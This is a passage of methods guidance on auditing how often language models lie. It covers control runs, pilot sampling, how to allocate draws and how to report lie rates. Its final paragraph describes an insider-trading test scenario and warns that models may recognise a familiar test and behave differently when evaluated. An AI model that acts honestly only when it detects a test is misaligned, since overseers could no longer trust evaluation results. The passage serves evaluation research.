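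3. Run the neutral control on the same questions, with the same answer format and judge. The auditor can then subtract the control rate question by question, as in a comparison of two models.
4. Run a pilot with at least two draws per question and more than one wording of some questions. Have people label some of the answers to measure the judge's error rates. If lies are rare, most of the labelled answers should be honest ones.
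5. Allocate the draws. With the variances from the earlier pilot, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points takes about 280 questions with five draws each, or about 380 with one draw each. If wording has a large effect, use the repeats for new wordings.
6. Report the distribution of lie rates across questions as well as the average. Readers should be able to see how many questions produced no lies, how many produced only lies, and how many produced both. Give the number of questions, wordings and draws, the settings, the control rate and the judge's error rates, and say whether the interval covers new questions or only the ones in the audit.

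Drawing more samples can't correct for a model that recognises the test. In the Aithos wording experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B made no illegal trades in 27,000 draws. But every variant kept the scenario's recognisable structure, so the models may have learned to refuse a well-known test. Libert and colleagues therefore wrote new scenarios for their main study.
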